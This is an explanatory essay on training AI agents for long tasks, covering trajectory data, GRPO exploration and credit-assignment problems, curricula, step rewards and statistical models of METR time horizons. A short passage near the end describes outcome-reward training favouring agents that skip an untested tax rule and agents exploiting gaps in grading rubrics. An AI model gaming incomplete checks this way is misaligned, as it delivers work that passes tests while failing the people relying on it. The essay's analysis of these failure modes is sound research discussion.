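A teacher can only produce examples of tasks it can do. *daVinci-Dev*, a study of coding agents, notes that even sophisticated agents solve few of the available problems, so developers discard most of their environments. One of two partial solutions the K2 Team found uses a helper model that can see the correct solution and the hidden tests, and adds hints to the teacher's reasoning without giving the solution away. Rerunning failed tasks with the helper raised the share of tasks with a successful trajectory from 54% to 73%.

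The K2 Team's other method makes long trajectories out of short ones by presenting successive pull requests from one project as a series of requests in a single session. The teacher handles one request at a time, but the resulting trajectory can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. This gives a model practice at working with a long history in its context. It is less clear how much practice it gives at long tasks in METR's sense, because different people could have handled many of the requests separately.

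Until 2025, developers mostly used agent trajectories in post-training, which turns a general text predictor into an assistant or agent. In 2026 several groups moved them into mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training that continues text prediction on more carefully chosen material. *SWE-Universe* describes using its 30 billion tokens this way. The K2 Team added trajectories as soon as it began lengthening its sequences. Its mid- and post-training material contained 106 million documents and trajectories totaling 1.17 trillion tokens. They averaged only about 11,000 tokens each, so very long examples were still a minority.

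*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) comes closest to testing the scarcity claim on larger models. The researchers gave versions of Nvidia's Nemotron models different amounts and kinds of mid-training, then the same fine-tuning on agent examples. Results improved as mid-training grew to 500 billion tokens. Ordinary software-engineering data without agent trajectories gave much smaller gains, as one would expect if ordinary records of software work lack something that agents need. The models improved in every harness tested, so they had not merely learned one harness's format. Their scores on BrowseComp also rose, although the recipe was designed for coding.

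The groups disagree about how good the examples need to be. *SWE-Universe* describes keeping only successful trajectories. For *OpenWebRL* (2026), researchers collected four attempts per web-browsing task from a teacher and had GPT-4.1 judge which succeeded. They deliberately fine-tuned the model on just 412 of the successes, covering 70 websites, before letting it learn from its own attempts. The K2 Team instead trained on nearly everything, including unverified trajectories, because it believes these still teach useful habits such as exploring a project, planning and recovering from errors.

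The K2 Team's approach seems to conflict with Men and colleagues' finding that poor examples ruin performance on long tasks, but the two kinds of imperfect data differ. A strong teacher that reaches a wrong answer after a sensible search still demonstrates how to search, while the poor examples in the crafting world were wrong moves with no reasoning. The K2 Team also checked the format and behaviour of every trajectory and returned to the correct ones at the end of training. Neither result shows how many wrong answers a large model can learn from without harm.

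### Where more long data was not enough

Adding long examples removed only a small part of the lag in the Nemotron experiments, which suggests that the shortage of data isn't the whole cause. On DeepSWE, the hardest benchmark the researchers used, mid-training raised the larger model's score from 11.7 to 15.7. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers warn that differences of one or two points may be noise. The four-point gain is probably real, but most of the difficulty remains.

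A gap between short and long tasks also remained in the crafting world, where long examples were plentiful. The model trained on half of them succeeded on 98% of attempts at short tasks and 75% at long ones. Short tasks average three steps, so a 98% success rate implies about 99.4% per step. At that rate, the model would complete even a 20-step task about 89% of the time. Its success rate on long tasks was well below that, so neither a shortage of long examples nor a constant error rate per step fully explains the gap.

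In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) directly tested whether longer examples are better. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 59,407 trajectories in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, completed tasks by typing commands into a terminal. One version was trained on only about the first 4,000 tokens of each trajectory, and others on the first 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000. Each version then made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of terminal tasks.

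| Tokens used per trajectory | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 | 10 hours |
| 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 22 hours |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 35 hours |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 | 51 hours |

For examples of up to 12,000 tokens, the results support the scarcity explanation. The model that learned only from the beginnings of trajectories tended to stop too early, which was also a common failure of GPT-4 and o1 on METR's tasks. As the examples grew longer, the number of attempts in which agents recovered from a problem and succeeded rose from 61 to 82. This makes sense, because a teacher's corrections come after its mistakes and a short excerpt often leaves them out.

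Extra material beyond 12,000 tokens added training time but no successes. The agents also averaged 12.7 rounds of interaction per successful attempt, up from 10.8. Dang and colleagues call this over-persistence, meaning the agent continues when it doesn't need to.

They explain the limit with a bound on how badly the student imitates the teacher over a whole task:

excess error ≤ B(H) + k × √((C(H) + log(2/δ)) / N)

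Here H is the number of teacher steps that the student learns from, N is the number of trajectories, k is a constant, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. B(H) is the error from never seeing what the teacher does after step H, and it shrinks as examples get longer. C(H) measures how varied the situations in the examples are, and it grows with length because trajectories that begin alike diverge. Longer examples therefore help until the added variety outweighs the added coverage. The bound concerns imitation, not success on tasks, and Dang and colleagues could measure only rough proxies for its terms. They did find that the models had more trouble predicting later parts of trajectories, even within the length they had trained on.

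Dang and colleagues lengthened the examples but kept their number fixed. Under the formula, the longest examples might well have helped if N had grown along with H. The result shows only that an 8-billion-parameter model couldn't make full use of the long endings of about 59,000 trajectories, not that long data is useless.

Training on selected long examples worked better than training on all of them. Dang and colleagues first trained a model on the opening 8,000 tokens of every trajectory. They then ranked the longer trajectories by the probability this model assigned to their continuations, and trained it further on the most probable ones. Using the top three quarters, at 16,000 tokens, raised successful attempts from 110 to 126 and the number of tasks solved in at least six of eight attempts from 9 to 14. Using the top half gave 122 successes and cut total training time by 23%. The ranking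 may matter less than these results suggest, because the least probable half gave 120 successes at the same length. Some of the improvement probably came from training in two stages.

Long training has side effects in other small models too. The K2 Team reports that extensive training on long tasks made its 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models prone to repetitive loops. It corrected this by training them further on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, drawn from the models' own loops. GPT-4 had a similar problem, which data was supposed to fix, so lengthening the examples seems to have brought it back in small models.

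Imitation also fails when no teacher can do the task. Developers can lengthen a session by joining smaller requests, or help a teacher with hints from a known solution. But if no available agent can finish a job and nobody has already solved it, there is no successful trajectory to copy. To train on such a job, developers have to let the model attempt it and reward the model for the result.

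## Rewards that arrive only at the end

Reinforcement learning requires a task whose result a program can check, but no successful example to copy. For the library upgrade, the program could run the shop's own tests at the end of each attempt and give a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. This is an outcome reward, because the first 99 steps receive no reward of their own.

In the most common version, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the current model attempts the same upgrade several times, say eight. It chooses its actions partly at random, so the attempts differ. The program scores each one, and the training algorithm converts each score r into an advantage:

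A = (r − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make actions from attempts with a positive advantage more likely and actions from attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The adjusted model makes the next eight attempts, and the process repeats, usually over thousands of different tasks.

As tasks get longer, successful attempts become rare, one score has to stand for more steps, and each attempt costs more.

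### Successes too rare to learn from

By the p^n formula, an agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes the upgrade about once in 170 attempts. A group of eight attempts contains no successes 95% of the time. Every score then equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the 800 steps. Researchers call this the exploration problem, because the method can only reinforce successes that the model reaches by chance on its own.

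*Explore More, Drift Less*, a study by researchers at Alibaba, gives a formula for how often a group is informative, meaning that it contains both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the group has m attempts, the chance is

1 − q^m − (1 − q)^m

For a task that the model completes 5% of the time, *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) gives a 34% chance that a group of eight attempts includes at least one success, and an 81% chance for a group of 32. The table applies the formula to the library upgrade.

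| Success rate per step | Successful attempts | Informative groups of 8 | Attempts needed for an 80% chance of an informative group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% | about 270 |
| 97% | 4.8% | 32% | about 33 |
| 99% | 37% | 97% | 4 |

A modest gain in accuracy per step makes a nearly untrainable task easy to train on. Once the model has mastered the task, it can learn little more from it, because a group of eight successes is as uninformative as a group of eight failures. Outcome rewards are therefore most useful on tasks that the model sometimes completes. Agents that can repair their mistakes succeed more often than these figures imply, but the pattern is the same.

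### One score for a hundred steps

When a group does contain a success, the algorithm still has to work out which actions deserve the credit. The rule it follows is called the policy gradient. For one attempt of T steps, the change to the weights is proportional to

g = (R − b) × [∇ log π(a₁ | h₁) + ∇ log π(a₂ | h₂) + … + ∇ log π(a_T | h_T)]

Here R is the reward and b is a baseline, such as the group's average score. The term π(a_t | h_t) is the probability the model gave to its action at step t, given everything it had seen, h_t. The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to raise this probability fastest. In GRPO, the advantage A replaces R − b. Because the reward is outside the brackets, it multiplies all T terms equally.

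If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. The algorithm reinforces all 100 actions of the successful attempt, including any pointless rereading of the release notes, and discourages every action in the failures. A failed attempt may have found the tax rule at step 12 and gone wrong only at step 95, but both steps get the same penalty.

The method is still right on average. Attempts that record the tax rule succeed more often than attempts that don't, so over enough attempts the credit for recording it outweighs the blame. But g is noisier for longer tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time, so R − b is either +0.5 or −0.5. Each term in the brackets varies at random with the action the model chose, and these variations are uncorrelated from step to step. Their variances add, so the noise in g grows with the square root of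 T. A 100-step task has about 4.5 times the noise of a five-step task and needs 20 times as many attempts to average it down to the same level, though its reward carries no more information.

Men and colleagues looked for this noise in their crafting models. They saved each model at intervals during training and measured how closely the direction its weights had moved so far matched the direction of their total change by the end. With GRPO, the match was poorer for models trained on longer tasks, as it would be if random credit were pushing the weights back and forth.

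Wasted moves are another sign of misplaced credit. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) compares GRPO with the method it proposes, evolution strategies, on Sudoku, with feedback only at the end on whether the model had solved the puzzle. On puzzles that need at least 15 moves, agents trained with GRPO took more and more unnecessary turns as training went on, while agents trained with evolution strategies stayed close to the shortest solution. Evolution strategies tries out slightly altered copies of the whole model and moves the weights towards the copies that score best, so it never has to divide the credit among actions. GRPO may simply have been harder to tune, but reinforcing every move of a successful attempt, useful or not, would produce the same increase in unnecessary turns.

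### What an attempt costs

One attempt at the 100-step upgrade produces about 300,000 tokens of commands and output. At 95% accuracy per step, it takes about 270 attempts, or 81 million tokens, to have an 80% chance of an informative group, meaning one with at least one success and one failure. That group supports a single adjustment on a single task. A five-step task at the same accuracy takes eight attempts, or 120,000 tokens, for an 87% chance. The upgrade is 20 times as long but takes nearly 700 times as many tokens to learn from.

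A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information, and only when passing and failing are equally likely. If one attempt in 170 succeeds, each attempt gives about 0.05 bits on average. Andrej Karpathy complained in 2025 that this kind of training sucks supervision through a straw, because a long attempt ends in one number that training then spreads over everything the model did. Toby Ord argued the same year that reinforcement learning becomes less efficient as tasks lengthen, because an attempt of any length yields at most one bit, whereas pre-training gets some information from every token of text.

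Long attempts also slow training, even when developers run them side by side, because each round has to wait for the previous one if the model is to learn from its latest behaviour. A hundred rounds take just over four days when each attempt lasts an hour, but almost two years when each lasts a week.

### Puzzles that differ only in length

Long real-world tasks usually differ from short ones in more than length, which makes it hard to tell whether length alone disrupts training. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks that shared the same rules and reasoning and differed only in the number of actions needed. One was Sudoku, where the number of empty cells sets the length. According to labindex's short summary of the paper, *horizon length*, their main model was the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, and they checked the findings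 on a 4-billion-parameter model and two commercial ones, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

Length alone made training severely unstable. WisPaper's summary, *The Hidden Wall* (2026), reports that the model improved steadily on shorter puzzles but its performance collapsed on longer ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to both exploration and credit assignment.

The two remedies in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reduce the number of decisions in an attempt. One lets the agent bundle several actions together, such as filling three Sudoku cells in one turn. The other splits the goal into subgoals that a program can check separately, such as completing one three-by-three block. Both made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. WisPaper reports that letting the model decide how many actions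 to bundle worked better than fixing the number.

Bundling presumably helps because the model makes fewer mistakes when it plans several cells together, and because training spreads the credit over fewer decisions. The model still has to fill the same number of cells correctly. In the library upgrade, the agent could write one script that renames the functions in all 40 files instead of editing each file separately. The change to the invoices would still need its own decision.

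Models trained with fewer decisions per attempt also did better on puzzles longer than any in their training. According to WisPaper, a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve puzzles with 45, but models did not generalize to puzzles that required an unfamiliar solving technique. Accuracy on familiar kinds of step can therefore survive a moderate increase in length. Sudoku makes this easier because the grid always shows everything the agent has done so far, and nothing like the tax rule can drop out of sight.

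### Starting with short tasks

If skill on short tasks carries over to somewhat longer ones, developers can lengthen the tasks in stages, a sequence called a curriculum. Training at each stage then helps the model succeed often enough at the next stage to learn from it.

Skill at short tasks doesn't transfer far to longer ones without further training. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B learned by imitation to complete every four-step task, but then completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Even when the researchers gave it a correct history, it chose the right next action only 69% of the time on eight-step tasks and 50% on 16-step tasks, so its earlier mistakes weren't the only cause of failure. The model could learn the longer tasks when trained on them directly.

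In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) made long practice problems by chaining short ones from the GSM8K school mathematics set. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10 for working 50 minutes at $12 an hour, and a wallet costs ten times that amount. A girl still needs $5 to buy the wallet, and that 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter. The model has to report how many pages the writer sends in a year, and it earns a reward only for this last answer, 1,040.

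They trained Qwen-2.5-3B on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 training steps at each length. Accuracy rose from 35% to 59% on chains of two, from 6.7% to 18.8% on chains of four, and from 3.6% to 9.8% on chains of five. They report a gain of up to 2.9 times, although the largest gain in these percentages is about 2.8 times.

The control experiments show the exploration problem directly. With the same method, training only on chains of five brought no improvement on long chains, and neither did training on a random mixture of all lengths with the same amount of computation. Training only on single problems helped little except on single problems. The curriculum worked because each stage made the next one learnable. Training on chains of up to three raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6% before the model had trained on any chains of that length.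 If all chains are equally hard, the formula for informative groups implies that the share of informative groups of eight rose from 43% to 74%.

Carrying results forward also seems to be a skill of its own. Before training, the model solved 83% of single problems, so chains of two should have succeeded about 69% of the time if mistakes were independent. They succeeded 35% of the time. Motwani and colleagues therefore write the chance that the chain is still correct after problem j as

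s_j = p × σ_j × s_(j−1)

where p is the accuracy on single problems and σ_j is the reliability of whatever else the chain demands at that point, such as keeping track of earlier answers. At two problems, σ starts at about one half. Early stages of the curriculum mainly raise p, and later ones raise σ.

*h1* also argues mathematically that a curriculum needs exponentially fewer attempts than training at the full length. The 2025 version states that the curriculum "achieves" this saving, and the later conference abstract states that it "could achieve" it. The model worked through each chain in a single written answer, without tools or an environment, so the experiment shows less about agents than about long reasoning.

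*R-HORIZON* (2025) tests stronger thinking models on similar chains. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from the 2025 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, but got every answer right in only 24.6% of chains of five. If its errors had been independent, it would have done so in about 51% of chains. The researchers found that models often stopped before answering every problem, and that when they checked their work, they looked only at the current problem and missed mistakes in earlier ones.

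The researchers then trained R1-Qwen-7B, a smaller thinking model, with GRPO on single problems or on chains. The table gives its accuracy on four sets of math problems, first as single problems and then as chains of two or eight problems, depending on the set.

| Training data | Single problems, average | Chains, average |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 66.4% | 20.1% |
| Single problems | 74.3% | 21.3% |
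| Chains of two | 76.1% | 36.5% |
| Chains of four | 73.7% | 43.2% |
| Mixture of one to four | 72.8% | 43.1% |

Training on single problems taught the model almost nothing about chains, which agrees with the smaller model's results. But the mixture of lengths worked as well as chains of four, whereas a mixture achieved nothing in Motwani and colleagues' experiment. The success rate probably explains the difference. *R-HORIZON* kept only chains that the model was expected to solve more than a quarter of the time, and at that rate 90% of groups of eight attempts would be informative. The 3-billion-parameter model solved fewer than 1 in 25 chains of five problems. A gradual curriculum seems to matter most when the model almost never succeeds at the full length.

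Training schedules that go from short to long also help agents that act in an environment. *Zero Intervention, Short Thinking, and More Actions*, a researcher's summary of work on training for multi-step tasks, compares three ways of limiting the number of steps. A fixed long limit gave poor results, and with a fixed short limit the model never learned to take more actions. Starting with a short limit and lengthening it worked better than either. *KLong* (2026) used a similar schedule on tasks too long for one context window. The model learned first by imitation on pieces of long trajectories, then by reinforcement learning with progressively longer time limits. The paper reports that the resulting agent clearly outperformed strong alternatives on very long tasks.

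### Rewards for steps and segments

Another remedy is to reward progress during the task. The simplest form replaces the single pass or fail with the fraction of tests that pass. If an attempt at the upgrade passes 190 of 200 tests, it earns 0.95 instead of 0. Groups in which every attempt fails can then still be informative, because some attempts pass more tests than others. However, attempts whose overall approach is wrong also get partial credit. If only one of the 200 tests covers the invoices, an agent that ignores the tax rule can still earn 0.995, so training does little to change its behaviour.

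A finer method estimates the chance of eventual success before and after every step, and rewards the difference:

credit for step t = V(h_(t+1)) − V(h_t)

V is the estimated chance of success given everything that has happened so far. Suppose the estimate rises from 40% to 60% when the agent records the tax rule at step 12. That step gets a credit of 0.2, whatever happens at step 95. If the mistake at step 95 cuts the estimate from 80% to 10%, that step gets a credit of −0.7. The credits for all the steps add up to the final result minus the first estimate, so nothing is counted twice. But if a second model learns to make the estimates from outcomes, it has the same shortage of successes to learn from. If a person or a stronger model supplies them, every judgement takes labour or computation, and some will be wrong.

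Kim and colleagues avoid estimates by using subgoals that give each segment its own check, which works when the segments are obvious in advance, as in Sudoku. *HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead separates the choice of a high-level plan from the low-level actions that carry it out, to make both exploration and credit assignment easier.

Chen and colleagues find the same shift across their survey, with researchers replacing single outcomes with judgements of the steps in both training and evaluation. They warn that if the training rewards and evaluation scores for those steps rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress, both can be wrong in the same way, and the evaluation won't reveal it.

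### A stronger model's judgement of every step

A stronger model can also guide the student as it works. In on-policy distillation, the student attempts the task by itself, and the teacher, without taking over, gives the probabilities it would have assigned to each possible next token. Training reduces the difference between the two models' probabilities at every token:

loss = sum over all turns k and tokens t of KL(p_(k,t) ∥ q_(k,t))

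Here p is the student's distribution, q is the teacher's, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when they match and grows as they differ more. Every token provides a training signal, so the student can learn even from a failed attempt. Because the student generates the attempts itself, it also gets guidance in the situations its own mistakes lead to, which ordinary imitation of the teacher's trajectories can't provide.

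Men and colleagues compared this method with GRPO on three of their crafting models. Poor examples had made up none, half or two thirds of the models' original training data. GRPO used only the final success or failure as feedback. The researchers trained the models with each method on alchemy tasks of one length, then tested them on tasks of every length in all three domains. The table shows the change in average success rate, in percentage points.

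| Poor examples in original training | GRPO, short tasks | GRPO, middle | GRPO, long | Teacher, short tasks | Teacher, middle | Teacher, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| Half | +10.0 | +13.5 | +12.3 | +16.6 | +15.2 | +15.1 |
| Two thirds | +7.4 | −0.3 | −1.6 | +18.4 | +18.9 | +18.6 |

The teacher's guidance worked over a wider range of task lengths and data quality than GRPO. Neither method helped when the original examples were all good, and both helped when half were poor. When two thirds were poor, GRPO helped only if it trained on short tasks, while the teacher's guidance added about 18 points at every length.

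Men and colleagues blame GRPO's failures on long tasks mainly on credit assignment, since long attempts mix good and bad actions. Exploration probably matters at least as much. The model whose examples were two thirds poor almost never completed a middle or long task before GRPO, so nearly all its groups would have contained only failures. They also found that in some of the hardest settings GRPO did not change the model at all at first. A lack of successes would explain this, whereas misplaced credit would have pushed the model in wrong directions.

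The teacher's guidance makes the student imitate one way of working and reduces the variety of its attempts. In the model with half poor examples, GRPO raised the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts from 44% to 53–55%, whereas the teacher raised it only to 46–48%. The result also depends on a nearly ideal teacher. When the teacher had learned different recipes for the same products, its guidance damaged what the student already knew without fully replacing it. Like imitation, the method needs somebody who already knows how to do the work.

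### The case for outcome rewards alone

*Explore More, Drift Less* disputes the idea that long tasks need more than outcome rewards. Earlier projects on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate everyday apps over dozens of turns, used groups of eight or fewer attempts. Some found that the hardest tasks harmed training and dropped them. The paper argues that these tasks only produced too few successes to learn from. A lone success in a large group of failures gets a very large advantage, so the few updates that came from successes were also erratic.

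Their method uses larger groups, sized from a trial run that estimates how often the model succeeds on the hardest tasks. It also addresses what they call policy drift. An environment has a limited number of checkable tasks, so training repeats them many times, and the model's behaviour can narrow until it stops exploring. To counteract this, the method adds a small penalty for moving too far from a reference version of the model.

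Trained this way, with no expert examples or step rewards, Qwen3-14B gained more than 50 points on AppWorld's normal test set and reached 86.9, the top score on the public leaderboard in February 2026. It scored 67.6 on a harder set. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same principles gained 16.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The gains over the untrained models are stronger evidence than the ranking because, as the researchers acknowledge, the leaderboard compares systems with different models and harnesses.

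This is good evidence that some of the supposed limits of outcome rewards came from too few attempts. Longer tasks still require many more attempts, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the success rate, which falls exponentially with length if errors compound. A curriculum or a better starting model can raise the success rate enough for a larger group of attempts to include some successes.

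### Slow results and results that no program can check

All of these methods need a result, and some results take weeks. If an agent designs a marketing campaign and the sales figures arrive six weeks later, developers who wait for the figures can complete only eight or nine rounds of training in a year. They can run many campaigns at once, but the model will have changed little between designing them and learning from them. Developers can get faster feedback by rewarding earlier signs of success, such as clicks on an advertisement, but this trains the agent to get clicks rather than sales.

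Other results arrive quickly but no program can judge them. In the library upgrade, the tests check only what somebody thought to test. If none of them covers the time on an invoice, an attempt that ignores the tax rule passes and earns a reward of 1, and its advantage is as high as that of an attempt that followed the rule. Following the rule takes extra steps, each of which can go wrong, so outcome-reward training would gradually favour agents that skip it, and more attempts would only speed this up.

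For work such as research, *KLong* presents an automated pipeline that produces long tasks together with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading the result. Rubrics let developers train agents on work that has no single right answer, but the criteria are hard to write because an agent that trains against a rubric for long enough will find out what it omits. Human experts could grade the results instead, but when one informative group takes 270 attempts, this is practical only for short tasks or for agents that already succeed fairly often.

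## Are long tasks harder, or only longer?

The five explanations so far treat length itself as the obstacle. Each attributes the lag to something that grows with the number of steps, such as the chances to make a mistake, the text to remember or the actions that share a single reward. If they are right, an agent that does one-hour jobs well needs only more reliability to do a week's work. The rival view is that long tasks demand abilities that short ones don't, in which case greater reliability won't be enough.

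### Judgement, expertise and the use of time

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* gives three reasons why long tasks might be a different kind of work. One is that success becomes harder to define. Short programming tasks, such as writing a ten-line function in one minute or fixing a simple bug in 15, have a clear right answer. An eight-hour task involves design choices, and a month's work involves talking to the people who want the software and keeping the code easy to maintain, which is hard for a program to check. Models seem to have worse taste than people who write code equally well. In the library upgrade, a model needs taste to decide where to put the time conversion so that the next programmer will find it, but not to rename a function.

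Kwa and colleagues saw something similar in their records. Agents often couldn't tell whether a solution was correct without a test or an answer checker. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length asked the agent to work out a hidden function while using probes sparingly. Agents also tended to assume they already knew how to proceed. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file that documented an interface, but the agents typically guessed at the interface and read the file only after an error.

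Another reason is the need for narrow expertise. Many of METR's longest tasks are problems in cryptography or machine learning that require practical know-how that is hard to find on the web. The METR researcher thinks this may explain much of agents' trouble with large projects in general, but doubts that it matters much on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues' comparison of people and models supports that doubt. Outside contractors working on METR's own code often didn't know the tools it used, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the project.

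The last reason, which the researcher considers neglected, is the need to manage time and resources. An agent can write a short function without a plan, but to get the best result from an eight-hour machine learning experiment, it has to divide its time and computing power among several ideas and drop the ones that aren't working. Models are poor at judging how long their work takes, and they often persist with a failing approach.

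Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 properties that make real work messy, such as novel situations, limited resources, irreversible mistakes, or no way to check the answer. The average task had 3.2 of these properties and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Among tasks of equal length, each additional property lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, so some of the apparent effect of length may come from messiness.

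This is the best direct evidence for the rival view, but it has limits. The researchers chose properties they expected to trouble current models, and messiness accounted for only about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain. Between January 2023 and May 2025, agents' success rates on tasks under an hour also rose by 40 percentage points on both messier and cleaner tasks.

### Task length as a difficulty rating

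The AI researcher Jacob Hilton turned the idea into a formula in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to contain an especially hard one. Hilton simplifies by assuming that only the hardest part matters. Each task T draws n_T random numbers, one for the difficulty of each part, and the model M draws n_M random numbers from the same distribution. The model succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Since any of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the highest of all, the chance of success is

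p(success) = n_M / (n_M + n_T)

A language model with a score of 60 has a 50% chance of completing a task with a score of 60, a 33% chance if the task's score is 120, and an 80% chance if it is 15. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for contests such as chess, has the same form, and chess players' Elo ratings are logarithms of such scores. Hilton's version treats the task as the language model's opponent and uses the task's length as the measure of its strength.

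If a task's score is proportional to the time it takes people, the formula becomes METR's curve with β equal to 1, and the model's score is its 50% time horizon. Hilton checked this by running METR's code on 14 models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that β ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 and averaged 0.86. He expected values slightly below 1, because errors in the human times flatten the curve. METR's regularisation mistake also flattened it a little.

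Hilton's formula also predicts that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, while the constant-hazard model predicts about a third. Kwa and colleagues measured a ratio between a sixth and a quarter, which is closer to Hilton's figure.

Hilton claims only that his model fits about as well as Ord's. The constant-hazard model leaves out agents' ability to recover from small errors, and his own leaves out the chance that they fail on parts easier than the hardest one. A better model would include both the number of parts and their difficulty, but he thought the data too noisy to fit one. Ord liked the idea but replied that an agent should have to get past every part in turn, so its overall chance of success is the product of a different probability for each part. Ord's constant-hazard model is the special case in which these probabilities are all equal, and the opposite extreme is a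 task that depends almost entirely on one very hard part. He described his model as a null hypothesis that he expected somebody to beat.

### A hazard rate that falls

Hamilton (2026) replaced Ord's curve with the Weibull distribution, the next simplest model in survival analysis. In terms of the 50% horizon h, it gives

p(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The parameter k describes how the hazard rate changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, as it does for infants, whose risk of dying is highest just after birth.

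Hamilton found k below 1 for every model in METR's data. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. He found no relationship between a model's size and its k. Progress came from changes in the other parameter, which lower the hazard by the same proportion throughout the task.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result because every model had a k significantly below 1. He didn't find the better fit decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He puts the typical k for agents at about 0.6. The table shows what the competing curves imply for an agent, or a person, at different multiples of the 50% horizon.

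| Curve | A tenth of the horizon | Half | Double | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 93% | 71% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Hilton's model (β = 1) | 91% | 67% | 33% | 11% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 (agents) | 84% | 63% | 35% | 9% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) | 74% | 58% | 41% | 22% |

The data don't show whether the Weibull curve or METR's fits better. Hamilton found that each curve fitted seven models better than the other did, with a slight overall advantage for METR's. When METR fitted the curves to some groups of tasks and predicted the results on others, the two did about equally well. The curves differ sharply outside the middle range of success rates, and Ord notes that the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's.

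Hamilton takes the falling hazard as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work, but Hilton's model produces a falling hazard without any recovery. Its hazard rate at time t is 1/(h + t), so by the time a task reaches the 50% horizon, the rate is half what it was at the start. The rate falls because doubling the number of parts sampled makes it only somewhat more likely that one of them is too hard for the agent.

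Hamilton's result counts against the simplest version of the rival view, that each minute of an eight-hour task is harder than each minute of a ten-minute task. If that were true, success rates would fall faster with task length than a constant hazard implies, and k would be above 1.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

The data in these analyses show how long each whole task takes a human and whether the agent passed it, but not when the agent went wrong. The "falling hazard" means only that agents do better on eight-hour tasks than their results on half-hour tasks would suggest if the hazard were constant. Hamilton warns that length and difficulty are practically the same thing in the available data, and he writes "task time/difficulty" because nobody can tell which one the curves describe.

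A mixture of tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks, which are hard, and eight hours on the other half, which are easy. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 25% of the time on the hard kind and 92% on the easy kind, an average of 58%. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds 6% and 84% of the time, an average of 45%. With a single constant hazard rate, success at two hours would be the square of success at one hour, or 34%. The hazard rate therefore appears to fall, although it is constant within each kind of task, because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early and its successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easy ones. A Weibull curve through these two points has a k of about 0.56, close to the value that Ord gives for agents.

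Ord had raised this possibility himself in 2025, but his 2026 post doesn't return to it.

Errors in the human times also create a mixture of true lengths among tasks listed at the same length. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Most of the longest task times are guesses, since METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If an agent has a constant half-life of one hour, and half the tasks listed as one hour really take 20 minutes while the other half take three hours, the agent succeeds on 46% of them. If tasks listed as two hours are wrong by the same factors, it succeeds on 32%, whereas a constant hazard would predict 21% from the one-hour result.

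A few odd failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the record had improved. This happened because the curve no longer had to fit failures on trivial tasks, so it became steeper.

METR's results also suggest that the curve's shape comes mostly from the tasks. METR predicted new results best when it gave every model the same slope and let only the horizon vary. If the shape depended on how well agents recover from mistakes, the shape should have changed as they got better at recovering, and o1 was much less prone than GPT-4 to repeating failed actions. A fixed mixture of easier and harder tasks would keep the shape roughly the same for every model.

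### Tasks of two minutes and tasks of thirty

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined METR's data in October 2026 without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. They used item-response theory, which exam designers use to work out from the answers alone how hard each question is and how able each candidate is. Their data covered 228 tasks and 26 models. For a model with ability α and a task with difficulty θ, the formula is

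log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

where p is the chance of success and β is the same for all models. They then let θ depend on the human time through a flexible curve, with extra terms for individual tasks and for groups of similar tasks.

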